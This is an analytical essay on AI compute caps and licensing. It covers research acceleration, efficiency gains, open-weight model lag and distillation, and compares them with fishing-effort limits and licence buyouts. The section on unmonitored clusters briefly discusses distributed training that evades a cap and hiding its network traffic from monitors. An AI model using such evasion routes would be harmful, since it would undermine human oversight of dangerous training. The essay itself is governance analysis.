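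Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used company data to estimate how well labour can replace research compute. In their baseline model, the two replaced each other easily. When they allowed for the rising cost of experiments near the size of the largest training runs, they found almost no ability to replace one with the other, which would mean that extra AI researchers barely speed up progress. They had little data, especially on companies' research compute and wages.

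The second result implies that a cap on single runs would ease the bottleneck that slows research. Experiments near the frontier become scarcer because frontier runs keep growing. If a cap stopped that growth, each such experiment would stop needing more compute while a company's stock of chips kept increasing, so the company could run more of them every year. A cap on total compute would not have this effect.

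#### Whether the important experiments must be large

Forethought doubts that researchers need experiments near frontier size. Over the past decade, training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so researchers could run fewer of these experiments, but algorithmic progress did not slow.

In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) replies that the "small" experiments of leading laboratories are now large by any other standard. A test on a few hundred H100s is small next to GPT-4's training run, but most independent researchers couldn't run one. Josephson's team at the University of Chicago reviewed innovations in several families of language models and divided them into those that help at every size and those that help only with a lot of compute. Multi-query attention, a technique that reduces memory use, looked unimportant in 2019 because the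 researchers who introduced it tested it on small models, but it became valuable as models grew.

The team also tested some innovations on a model of 165 million parameters. Three that help at every size together cut compute by a factor of 3.5. One of them, FlashAttention, performs the same calculation faster, so its speedup would not reduce the total counted under a limit in FLOP. Josephson estimates that the Transformer cuts compute by a factor of 10 to 50 in large runs, and that innovations which need a lot of compute account for perhaps 99% of the total gain. The team tested only one small model and classified the innovations partly from the literature.

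Barnett's count and Josephson's review appear to conflict because they measure different things. The Transformer, for example, took little compute to invent but was most valuable in large runs. A cap can let researchers discover a method but prevent them from getting its full benefit, so a company under a cap might keep finding new methods and still improve slowly.

DeepSeek found efficiency gains through experiments much smaller than a full training run. Its V3 model took about 2.8 million chip-hours to train on H800s, against 30.8 million on more powerful H100s for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Josephson attributes the difference to methods that work best at scale. In Barnett's list, three of the methods DeepSeek developed or adapted for its models each took between 1.2 and 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP, about 4 to 6% of V3's final run. A cap just above the size of V3 would have allowed those experiments.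 Regulators who want to slow research would need to limit total compute or set the cap on single runs at least ten times lower.

### AI-run research in 2026

The strongest evidence that labour matters comes from companies whose AI systems now do much of the work. METR (2026) estimated how much an eightfold rise in code output at Anthropic would increase researchers' productivity. A researcher who used to spend half their time coding would become 8^0.5, or 2.83, times as productive. METR's other economic models also gave a factor above two. The estimate assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and that AI doesn't help with other tasks.

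In November, METR published the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic, which are quoted in Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of a general capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and thought AI's help with research probably explained most of the change. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, humans still direct the work, and staff using the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. Their estimate is far above the measured acceleration in capability scores.

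METR found no evidence that a shortage of compute for experiments would hold up progress during the next 12 months. It was not confident in that judgement, which changed several times as more data arrived. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) says that sceptics therefore found METR's report hard to judge, and that others questioned METR's independence because it relies on Anthropic's cooperation. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions, but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI speeds up research.

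The acceleration is hard to reconcile with the strict version of Whitfill and colleagues' model, in which progress can double only if the growth rate of research compute also doubles. It does not disprove the model, because METR's public finding concerns training compute and does not show how fast experimental compute grew. Anthropic was also adding chips throughout the period. The report is good evidence that AI labour can speed up research when compute is plentiful, but much weaker evidence about a company whose compute a government has frozen.

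*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists the inputs that could hold back AI-run research: human labour, compute for experiments, compute for running the AI researchers, compute for training, and data. A cap on individual training runs limits only the compute for training. A company that reaches the cap can use its chips to run experiments and AI researchers, so automated research would undermine this kind of cap most. A cap on total compute limits all three uses, but a company could still move chips from customers to research unless the regulator also controlled how the company allocated its chips.

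### Anthropic's delayed training run

Anthropic recently postponed a large training run while continuing smaller-scale research. On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that the company had moved pre-training of its next model from November to January so it could improve security and alignment, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report. The delay will last at least six weeks, and longer if Anthropic is not satisfied with its progress on safety by January.

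Amodei called the delay substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, in its December post *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, modelled how long the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities and found a median of 2 to 3 days, about a twentieth of the six weeks. Both judgements can be right, because a company can give up much of its lead over rivals without greatly changing when somebody develops a dangerous system.

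A postponed run also loses less than six weeks of progress because researchers can keep improving their methods. Anthropic can use those improvements when pre-training starts in January, and the model may be better than if it had started in November. But the company gave up some research effort. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that it had already moved dozens of technical staff, mainly from reinforcement learning, pre-training and inference, to safety and security work, and was now moving more than 100 others.

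The estimate of 2 to 3 days is a poor guide to the effect of a permanent cap. Anthropic expects to train its model at the planned size after a short wait, but a company under a cap could never do so. The gap between its largest permitted run and the run it would have chosen would widen every year.

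## How quickly efficiency gains reach developers without a licence

A cap or a licence restricts only the developers it covers. Companies outside the scheme can still use better methods, cheaper chips and other people's models. How soon they match the licence holders depends on how much compute they can use and how fast the methods spread.

### The access effect and the performance effect

In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz summarise a working paper they wrote with Nicholas Brown. They combine cheaper hardware and better methods into one measure, the capability that a dollar of training compute buys. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

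As training costs fall, more developers can reach a given capability (the **access effect**). A given budget also buys more capability, so the biggest spenders can build more capable models than before (the **performance effect**). With both effects, smaller developers do not necessarily catch up. The largest developer reaches a dangerous capability first, and by the time a small company gets there, the leader has moved on to something more dangerous. Heim and Pilz call the time in between a critical period, when governments can prepare and the leader can use its stronger model to build defences. They assume that all developers get each improvement equally and that budgets stay constant, but in practice the leaders have raised their spending faster than anyone else.

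A cap that limits the largest developers leaves the access effect intact but removes part of the performance effect. Licence holders still benefit from better methods, but they can't use cheaper chips to train with more operations, as a smaller company below the cap can. If a company can afford a tenth of the computing the cap allows, its budget never grows, and the price of computing keeps halving every two years, as it roughly did from 2006 to 2021, the company will reach the cap in a little under seven years.

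A licence threshold below the cap prevents this, as long as the company obeys it. If the cap is 10^26 FLOP and developers need a licence above 10^25, an unlicensed company can use at most a tenth of the compute a licence holder can, however cheap chips become. With equally good methods, it matches the licence holders' present models after one year if efficiency improves 10× a year, about two years at 3×, and five at 1.57×. Slower gains therefore lengthen the critical period. But capability outside the licence scheme still rises every year, and the licence holders have a smaller lead to use for defence than if they could keep increasing their compute.

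### How the gains spread, and which travel badly

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether developers with about a tenth of the leaders' compute can make up the difference. Many Chinese companies are in this position. For example, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

Published research is the most open channel, but a public announcement can be enough for other developers to reproduce an advance. A small academic team came fairly close to matching AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release and before DeepMind had published the full details. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several companies built their own within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took about a tenth of o1's training compute, though its figure for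 o1 is a guess.

Researchers also take methods with them when they change jobs, but they move in both directions, and the richest companies can outbid the rest. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for living costs.

Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, let a developer skip most of the training. Heim and Pilz point out that nobody can reverse such a release.

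Distillation, which trains one model on another's output, gives followers the largest advantage over leaders and takes little data. DeepSeek's own distilled models learned from about 4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of R1's output, while MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. Smaller distilled models perform worse. On a mathematics competition test, R1 scored 80%, a distilled model nearly as large scored 73%, and one about a twenty-fifth of R1's size scored 29%. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can reduce the compute needed for a broad set of abilities several-fold, but probably not tenfold.

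Other gains are harder to pass on:

- **Scale-dependent methods** are easy to copy but give a small developer less.
- **Training environments** are the practice tasks on which a model learns by trial and error through reinforcement learning. A company can distil some reasoning ability from a rival's answers, but for a wide range of tasks it probably still has to build its own environments and pay for the practice.
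- **Feedback from users** stays with the company that has the users. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) identifies continuous reinforcement learning from this feedback as the first clear technical area that closed laboratories could dominate.
- **Hardware tuning** is specific to a chip. DeepSeek has to adapt its software to move from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

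Copying has not replaced research at MiniMax and Zhipu, which still use much more compute for experiments than for their final training runs. A cap may also slow the spread of methods, because a licence holder that can't use more compute than its rivals has more to lose by publishing.

### How far open-weight models lag

The best available measure of how fast followers catch up is the lag of open-weight models behind the best closed ones, which has been short for two years. In October 2025 Epoch AI put the average lag at three months on its general capability index. In May 2026 it found that the lag had averaged four months since January.

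*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the time between a publicly available closed model first reaching a score and the release of the weights of a major open model that matches it. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight model, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. By December 3, 93 days had passed since a closed model first reached its score. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was about six months behind. The lag shows no steady trend, and these figures probably understate it because closed laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

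Open models lag further behind on tests with secret questions. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found them four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones. When the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) revised its index in October so that 60% of it used private test sets or held-out answers, the gap between the best closed and open models grew from 3 points to 12. Some developers of open models may be tuning them to published questions, which would make them look closer to the best closed models on general indices than they are.

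The lag between open-weight and closed models matters most for dangerous capabilities such as hacking. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, describes the lag as preparation time for defenders, who can use the best closed systems before attackers have anything comparable. Its 2026 analysis put the lag in hacking ability at four to seven months, down from six to ten, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months using different tests. Models that far behind can still do harm. Epoch AI found that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

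The lag may now be growing. Tom's Hardware reported in late November that Chinese models, which include most of the leading open-weight ones, could fall up to nine months behind. The US Commerce Department has tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies from data centres elsewhere in Asia, and American companies have strengthened their defences against distillation.

#### What the lag means for a licence

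A developer can catch up with far less compute than the leader used. In the data behind its May estimate, Epoch AI lists Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, at 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP and a capability score of 148. OpenAI's GPT-5, released less than six months earlier, scored 150 with an estimated 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, about eleven times as much. The GPT-5 figure is speculative, but a licence threshold of 10^25 FLOP would have covered GPT-5 but not Kimi K2.5.

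The gap of a few months may not apply to small groups, because Moonshot is a well-funded company and its models are no longer small. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), and was by far the largest open-weight model when it appeared. Its weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, and a recommended set-up uses 64 or more chips, according to a September study by Mozilla reported in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla put the best open model that fits on one server 10 index points below the top, and the best that fits on one chip 23 points below. But smaller models are improving too. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models able to run on a consumer graphics chip matched frontier performance within a year or less.

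### When dangerous training fits on an unmonitored cluster

In *The Closing Window*, published in August 2026, Barnett argues that efficiency gains could eventually make a compute cap impossible to enforce. A cap works only if developers need large, monitored clusters to train advanced models, and if models trained below the cap are not dangerous. More efficient methods threaten both conditions. If developers can train dangerous models with less compute than the cap allows, the regulator can lower the cap. Once a small cluster is enough, lowering the cap no longer helps, because inspectors don't know where the small clusters are. Barnett's extreme case is a dangerous model that someone could train on one consumer chip. He considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, because researchers can't be made to forget a method.

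How soon this could happen depends on how much compute a dangerous model takes today, which nobody knows. The table shows how long it would be before someone could train one within a year on various machines, assuming it takes 10^26 FLOP today. The draft treaty would allow at most sixteen H100s outside monitored sites.

| Yearly efficiency gain | One H100 | 16 H100s | 100 linked groups of 16 H100s |
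|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57× | 18 years | 12 years | 18 months |
| 1.9× | 13 years | 8 years | 13 months |
| 3× | 7 years | 5 years | 8 months |
| 10× | 3.5 years | 2 years | 4 months |

The last column shows the effect of distributed training, in which separate clusters train one model over a network. It assumes that linking the clusters wastes nothing, which is too optimistic, but even a wasteful link would save years. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, having internet providers look for the traffic from such a run, or asking intelligence agencies to find it. A skilled group might hide the traffic.

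The argument holds only if efficiency keeps improving after the cap begins, the methods save as much in small runs as in large ones, and the group has the methods, the data and enough skill to use them. The licence holders may be keeping the methods and data secret. If a government also froze the compute for experiments, the equation of Whitfill and colleagues, starting from a rate of 3× a year, would lengthen the five years in the table to between 10 and about 180 years, depending on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Better chips would strengthen Barnett's case, because the same number of machines would do more each year.

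The argument could hold even if methods improve slowly, because of distributed training and the spread of chips. Barnett therefore recommends that governments act on hardware now by tracking existing chips, building location checks into new ones, and encouraging small buyers to rent computing from large data centres instead of owning it. He also thinks governments would need some restrictions on research to hold back AI for more than a few months. The fastest estimates he cites support this claim, but the fixed-compute rates support it much less clearly.

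Somebody could also get a dangerous model without training it. Barnett notes that a developer may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a model that then runs on a few. If a licence holder publishes the weights or a thief copies them, the cap on training no longer protects anyone from that model. Large models offer some protection because they need so much memory. Sixteen H100s have about 1.3 terabytes, which is too little to hold Kimi K3 without further compression. But letting licence holders release weights would defeat much of the purpose of licensing.

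### Limiting the leaders may slow the followers

Companies that trail the leaders copy them, so a cap on the leaders could also slow companies it does not cover. The AI Futures Project estimates that the American lead is four to eight months, and that China would need about a year to close it if American companies stopped. Chinese progress would then be a third to two-thirds as fast as it is now.

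The slowdown in China this autumn is consistent with this but doesn't prove it, because tighter defences against distillation came at about the same time as the new limits on renting chips. Zhipu has reportedly delayed releases for lack of chips. Several Chinese laboratories also deny that distillation explains their progress, and DeepSeek has developed important methods of its own. Companies that make their own discoveries would keep progressing at some speed, and they could eventually overtake American developers if the cap applied only to Americans.

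A cap on single training runs would also affect the two kinds of copying differently. A capped leader could still discover methods in small experiments, and followers could still learn them from papers and from staff who move. But the cap would hold back the next generation of teacher models, and licence holders could also restrict access to existing ones, as they already do with some. The AI Futures Project's proposed limit on development compute would slow the discovery of methods as well, so followers would have fewer new methods and teacher models to copy from than under a cap on single training runs.

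## Limits on fishing boats and gear, and the rise in fishing power

Fisheries regulators had to deal with efficiency gains long before anyone proposed a compute cap. Many limited the number of boats, the size and engine power of each boat, or the days it could spend at sea. The remaining boats kept getting better at catching fish, and scientists have tried to measure how fast.

Governments turned to limits on boats and gear because nobody owns a fish until somebody catches it. A skipper who leaves fish in the sea to breed will probably lose them to another boat. *Commercial Fishing* (Read and Buck, 1997), a report for the US Congress, describes how owners then buy better equipment, the stock shrinks, and owners buy still better equipment to keep up their catch. Regulators could limit the catch itself, but that is hard to check where small boats land fish at many different places. *How to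 ensure sustainable fisheries while renewing the EU fishing fleet* (Bastardie, Wakeford and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a reason why authorities in places like the Mediterranean sometimes prefer to limit effort and equipment.

A simple equation connects such a limit to the number of fish caught:

catch = fishing power × effort × stock

Effort is the amount of fishing, such as boats' total days at sea. Fishing power is how much one boat catches per day from a given stock. If a boat takes a hundred-thousandth of the stock each day, 100 boats that each fish for 200 days take about 20% of the fish in a year. If better gear raises fishing power by half, the same boats take about 30% in the same number of days. Capping boats and days limits effort but not fishing power, just as a compute cap limits training compute but not the efficiency multiplier.

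### Capital stuffing

An owner who may not add a second boat can still invest in the first by fitting a bigger engine, lengthening the hull or using a larger net. Economists call this capital stuffing. It means each licence covers more fishing than the regulator intended.

Some owners build boats to fit the wording of a rule. In 1985 the British government issued licences for its most threatened stocks to boats longer than 10 metres. According to Read and Buck, owners responded with "rule beaters" just under that length, and in 1992 the government stopped issuing new licences for boats of any length. When it began buying out boats in 1993, it measured them in capacity units:

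units = length × width + 0.45 × engine power

Length and width are in metres and engine power is in kilowatts. A boat 15 metres long and 5 metres wide with a 200-kilowatt engine has 165 units. So does a 12-metre boat of the same width with a 233-kilowatt engine. The formula stops an owner from gaining units by trading length for power, but it leaves out nets, winches and electronics, so an owner can spend money on those without using up units.

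A limit on engine power leaves similar gaps. Eigaard (2010), in *Management challenges from technological development in commercial fisheries*, describes twin trawling, in which a boat tows two nets side by side and sweeps a path about a third wider with the same engine. Over the past 25 years or so, this has become normal in many fisheries for fish that live near the seabed.

### Technological creep

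Fishing power also rises when nobody is trying to get round a rule. Eigaard reports interviews with the skippers of about a tenth of the Danish trawlers and gillnetters that catch bottom-living fish. They most often invested in new equipment to catch more fish, but also to make their boats safer and more comfortable, cut costs, or get a better price for the catch. Scientists call the resulting gradual rise in fishing power "technological creep".

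Part of the gain comes from learning to use a device. *Effort creep in longline and purse seine CPUE* (Hoyle, 2024), a review for tuna scientists, cites a study of Australian prawn trawlers that installed satellite positioning. A receiver alone raised fishing power by 4%. With a plotter, which draws the boat's track on a chart, the gain was 7% in the first year, 9% in the second and 12% in the third. A study of the Indian Ocean tuna fleet, *How technical change has boosted fish aggregation device productivity*, found a similar delay between new technology and its gains in one of the fleet's two ways of fishing.

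Other improvements need hardly any new equipment. Japanese longliners, which set lines carrying thousands of baited hooks, used to have all their bait in the water at dawn. They later left more of it out at dusk and through the night. Hoyle reports that bait available at both dawn and dusk catches about twice as many bigeye tuna as bait available only at dawn.

Much of the information that helps skippers find fish comes from outside the boat. They can get satellite images of sea temperature, forecasts of ocean currents, and the positions of rival boats, often for free. By one estimate, better radio roughly doubled the fishing power of Japanese purse seiners in the 1950s. These boats surround a school of fish with a net, and finding the school is much of the work. Today they also release fish aggregating devices (FADs), which are floating rafts that attract tuna. Buoys on the rafts carry satellite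 positioning and echo-sounders, and companies share the readings among their boats. Hoyle concludes that a single boat has become almost irrelevant as a unit for measuring the search for fish.

### How fast fishing power rises

Scientists often estimate creep by comparing boats that have a device with boats that lack it, but they usually have records only of major equipment. They can also compare boats that join a fleet with boats that leave it, though this misses improvements to boats that stay. Hoyle prefers to compare catch rates with a separate measure of the stock because this captures all the improvements together, but few tuna fisheries have such a measure.

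The 3.2% average in the table comes from *Technological Development and Fisheries Management*, a 2014 review by Eigaard and colleagues that covered electronics, gear, engines, deck equipment and catch handling. In 2019, Palomares and Pauly of the University of British Columbia collected 51 estimates, and the university's summary put the average at 2% a year.

| What researchers measured | Yearly rise in fishing power |
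|---|---|
| Effect of new equipment, average of many studies, 2014 review | 3.2% |
| 51 published estimates, Palomares and Pauly | Mostly 2–4% |
| Fleets worldwide, *A database of mapped global fishing activity 1950–2017* | 3.5% on average (industrial 1.4%, small-scale 5%) |
| Japanese longliners in the western Pacific, replacement of boats only, 1980–1998, Hoyle | 0.5% for bigeye tuna, 1.4% for yellowfin |
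| Four purse-seine fleets in the western and central Pacific, 1993–2010, Hoyle | 3.8% |

Purse seiners probably improve faster than longliners because they depend on more kinds of technology. Hoyle links this difference to a study of 1,757 technology fields in American patents, in which the fastest-improving fields almost always relied on software.

These estimates could be too high or too low. Palomares and Pauly found that short studies report faster creep than long ones, and fitted a curve:

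yearly creep in % = 13.8 × (years studied)^(−0.511)

The formula gives a rise in fishing power of 4.3% a year for a ten-year study and 1.3% a year for a hundred-year one. The proposed explanation is that researchers tend to publish when an effective new device has just arrived, so short studies exaggerate the long-run rate. Hoyle argues instead that long studies understate it, because they leave out equipment added to existing boats and the knowledge that crews build up. Catches can also fall even as boats improve, because fish that escape a hook may learn to avoid the next one, and the fish that are easiest to catch are caught first.

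Creep can also hide the decline of a stock. *Technological creep masks continued decline in a lobster (Homarus gammarus) fishery* combined fishermen's knowledge of old gear with experimental fishing on Norway's coast to estimate how much better modern traps are. Catch rates after the 1980s looked stable, but they showed a substantial decline once the researchers corrected for better traps.

Hoyle considers a creep rate of zero rarely plausible, but eight of the ten tuna assessments that Hoyle lists with a figure for longliners assumed it. When scientists tested adding creep of 1% a year to the 2022 assessment of Indian Ocean bigeye tuna, their estimate of the remaining stock fell from 27% of its unfished size to 17%.

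### How much effort must fall to stand still

If fishing power grows 3% a year, it doubles in about 23 years (ln 2 / ln 1.03). A regulator who wants boats to take the same share of the stock every year must cut effort by just under 3% a year, dividing it by 1.03 each time. Scherrer and Galbraith (2020), in *Regulation strength and technology creep play key roles in global long-term projections*, use this rule in a model of the world's fisheries, setting permitted effort equal to the target fishing pressure divided by current fishing power.

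The table applies the rule to a fleet that starts with 1,000 days at sea.

| Yearly creep | Days allowed after 10 years | Days allowed after 25 years | Time until the allowance halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4% | 870 | 706 | 50 years |
| 2% | 820 | 610 | 35 years |
| 3% | 744 | 478 | 23 years |
| 5% | 614 | 295 | 14 years |

A regulator who keeps the fleet's limit at 1,000 days may not notice for a long time that the stock is shrinking. If fishing power rises by 3% a year and the stock shrinks at nearly the same rate, the catch per day stays level even though half the fish are gone after 23 years.

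Scherrer and Galbraith found the same pattern when they assumed that fishing power rises by 5% a year until 2100. Under weak regulation, catches held steady for a time and profits rose while the stock kept shrinking. They compare the regulator's task to the Red Queen's race in *Through the Looking-Glass*, where Alice has to run to stay in the same place. That rate is at the top of the measured range, so the decline would probably be slower in most industrial fisheries.

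European Union law requires no such yearly cut. It sets a ceiling on the total engine power and tonnage of each country's fleet. An owner who wants to add a boat must first withdraw at least as much power and tonnage. The rule does not account for the newer boat's greater fishing power. Bastardie and colleagues found every coastal member state below its ceilings, after yearly falls in power and tonnage since 2000. But in 2022, 20% of the groups of boats assessed in the North Atlantic (29 of 143) still relied too heavily on overfished stocks. In the Mediterranean and Black Sea, 88% of boats (13,748 of 15,563) did, although most were in groups whose position was improving.

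Eigaard reproduces an earlier European Commission chart in which the fleet's engine power falls after 1992 while its effective capacity grows. The growth comes from an assumed creep of 3% a year, so the chart illustrates the problem but doesn't measure it. The poor state of the stocks is better evidence that the ceilings were too loose, but some of those stocks were in trouble before the ceilings existed.

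### British Columbia's salmon boats

In September 1968 Jack Davis, Canada's fisheries minister, announced a limit on licences for salmon boats in British Columbia. According to Hakai Magazine, anyone who had caught more than 4,500 kilograms of pink or chum salmon in the 1967–68 season, or the equivalent in other species, got a licence they could later sell. Smaller operators got one that expired when they retired. Read and Buck add that many licences went to boats that fished only occasionally, in years when salmon were plentiful. The limit was therefore loose from the start, because owners could fish much more without new licences.

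Owners then enlarged their boats. After years of this, the government made rules against increasing a boat's capacity, but these had limited success. By the 1980s the province's whole commercial fleet had about 1,000 fewer boats but more capital invested in it.

The government also doubled licence fees in 1970 to pay for buying boats out. In 1972 it bought 362 boats for about C$6 million, in the order in which owners applied. These were 4.5% of the licensed boats but had landed only 3.9% of the previous year's catch. If fishing power rose by 3% a year, the remaining boats would have made up for that lost catch in about 16 months. The government resold the boats for 43% of what it had paid, partly because it barred them from all of the province's fisheries.

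A second buyout in 1981 removed only 36 boats with a federal grant of C$2.9 million. If officials spent the whole grant, each boat cost about C$80,000, compared with about C$17,000 in 1972. Inflation accounts for part of the rise, and in 1981 officials were trying to buy as much capacity as they could. A report commissioned after the buyout roughly estimated that a stable and healthy fishery would require halving the number of boats. It recommended permits restricted to one area and one type of gear, which would have made it harder to shift fishing effort between areas and gear types.

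In 1996, 28 years after the licence limit, the government still aimed to halve the fleet, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Troubled Waters*. Salmon numbers had fallen along the whole coast by then, so capital stuffing was not the only cause of the fishery's trouble. The number and size of the boats show where owners put their money, but not how much more salmon each boat could catch.

### Limits on days at sea

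A regulator can also limit the time that boats spend fishing. The Faroe Islands, in the North Atlantic, switched from limits on the catch to limits on fishing effort. Eigaard cites a study of Faroese pair trawlers, which work in twos to tow one net. Their catch per day of saithe, a relative of cod, rose by 50% after the switch. The owners had replaced old boats with modern ones of the same official capacity that could tow faster and for longer. At the usual 3% a year, a 50% rise would take almost 14 years.

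The western Pacific has the largest scheme of this kind. Most of the region's purse seining for tuna takes place under the Vessel Day Scheme, which a group of island countries called the Parties to the Nauru Agreement runs. They agree on a total number of fishing days per year, divide the days among themselves by formula, and sell them to fishing companies at or above a minimum price. A day spent searching for fish counts even if the crew never sets the net. Companies can claim back days on which a boat was not fishing.

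A company that pays by the day has a strong reason to catch more each day, but Hamer and Teears (2026), in *Examining indicators of effort creep in the WCPO purse seine fishery*, found little sign that this happened. Between 2008 and 2024, boats in the member countries' waters set their nets just under once a day on average, and this rate declined slightly. The catch per set varied from year to year without a lasting trend. Hamer and Teears also divided the catch per fishing day of skipjack, the main species, by the estimated size of the stock to get a rough measure of fishing power. This measure did not rise in the countries' waters and rose very slightly elsewhere.

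Earlier estimates did find a rise in fishing power. Hoyle cites a 2021 study that put it at 3 to 6% a year in the same countries' waters between 2006 and 2018. Hamer and Teears' own measure also showed a slight rise, of about 2% a year, when they used the 2022 assessment of the skipjack stock, but none when they used the 2025 assessment. Their result therefore depends on the 2025 assessment being sound. The 2022 one relied partly on purse seiners' own catch rates and assumed no rise in fishing power, and if the 2025 one did the same, the comparison would be biased towards finding no rise. Hamer and Teears acknowledge that better technology could be making up for a shrinking stock. The office that runs the scheme submitted the paper jointly with them.

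Part of the disagreement may come from how people count fishing days. Vidal, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of activities within the purse seine fishery through time*, compared captains' logbooks with observers' records and satellite tracks. Fishing days in the logbooks fell 12%, from 43,362 in 2010 to 38,097 in 2023, while total days at sea hardly changed, from 54,634 to 54,250. Captains increasingly recorded time as travel that they would once have recorded as searching. That may be partly honest, since a captain whose buoys report where the tuna are can sail straight to them. But anyone who relied on the logbooks would overestimate the growth in catch per day.

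Vidal and colleagues tested how much this mattered by reclassifying some of the travel as fishing. That added only 2 to 6% to the fishing days in recent years, but counting nearly every day at sea as a fishing day added 42% in 2023. Hamer and Teears now estimate fishing days from satellite tracks instead.

### Why some limits held

If the Pacific scheme did hold, timing probably helped, because the countries introduced it when companies had largely finished switching to drifting FADs with tracking buoys. The catch per set on floating objects had risen steadily from 1990 to about 2007 as companies made this switch. Later improvements, such as echo-sounders on the buoys, seem to have added less than people expected.

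The scheme's rules also made it harder to make up for limited fishing days by other means. A boat that follows a drifting FAD from one country's waters into another's must pay for access there, so companies gain less from having many FADs. Regulators can track every boat by satellite and require observers on board. Each year the member countries receive a report on whether the average fishing day has become more effective, which gives them a reason to cut the total number of days if it has.

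Hoyle cites a history that found almost no innovation in the Dutch herring fishery for more than 300 years, from the sixteenth century to the nineteenth, because the law prevented it. Such a rule would block creep today, but it would also hold back important improvements in safety and fuel use. Bastardie and colleagues point out that crews have the most accidents while handling gear, and that more efficient boats can burn less fuel and earn enough to pay for safer equipment. They would rather allow better technology and reduce the amount of fishing to match.

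Regulators in the Indian Ocean have begun to limit one of the substitutes directly. In 2019 they allowed each purse seiner 300 active buoys, and they have since lowered the limit to 250, starting in January 2026, and 225, starting in January 2028. The limit therefore falls by a quarter in nine years, or about 3% a year, which is close to the average rate of technological creep. It covers only the number of buoys, so companies can still gain by fitting better echo-sounders to the buoys they keep.

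## Fishing licence buyouts and what the remaining boats did

Many governments limited fishing licences only after issuing too many. They then tried to shrink the fleet by paying owners to leave, in what are called buyout, buyback or decommissioning schemes. The mostly rich countries of the OECD spent about $430 million on buyouts in 2005, according to the OECD's *Reducing Fishing Capacity* (2009).

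A buyout tightens a limit all at once, so the remaining boats have fewer competitors and often earn more. Fishing fleets have made up for the missing boats because the least efficient boats sold first, idle licences came back into use, sellers returned to fishing, and the remaining owners invested their higher profits.

### How a buyout works

Taxpayers usually pay for buyouts, but *Lessons from Fisheries Buybacks*, a survey of schemes around the world, also describes several that the industry paid for, since the boats that stay get much of the benefit. In these schemes, the government typically lends the money and recovers it through a fee on the fish that boats land. In Japan in the early 1980s, the remaining tuna longliners compensated the owners of 169 boats that left, using government loans for 80% of the cost. In Texas, recreational anglers helped to buy out shrimp licences by paying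 more for their saltwater fishing stamps.

Officials often set the price by reverse auction, in which owners state how much they would accept and the government takes the best offers. If officials compare the offers by price per tonne of boat, owners who catch little have an advantage, because their boats are worth less to them than busy boats of the same size. If officials compare the price with the boat's past catch or revenue, they remove more fishing for the same money. American officials found that they could buy a boat in New England for about one year's gross revenue.

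Officials must also decide what to do about the boat. If they retire only the licence, the owner can take the boat to another fishery. Washington State paid salmon fishermen more if they promised to keep their boats out of the state's salmon fishery for ten years. Other schemes require owners to scrap the boat. Norway let owners sell theirs abroad, which may just move the overfishing to another country. Scrapping achieves little if owners can build replacements, and the first two rounds of the European Union's programme did not prevent this.

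### The weakest boats sell first

Owners know much more about their boats than the officials buying them. The owner of an old boat that needs repairs will sell at a price that the owner of a good boat would refuse. Economists call this adverse selection. Many sellers in past buyouts were also close to retirement and would soon have left fishing without being paid to.

Suppose the government buys 30 boats from a fleet of 100, but those 30 hold only 15% of the fleet's fishing power. The other 70 boats hold 85%. If their fishing power grows by 3% a year, a typical rate of technological creep, the fleet returns to its old level after

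years = ln(1 / 0.85) / ln(1.03) ≈ 5.5

If the 30 boats had been average, they would have held 30% of the fishing power, and the same calculation would give about 12 years. A regulator who counted only boats would report a 30% cut in both cases.

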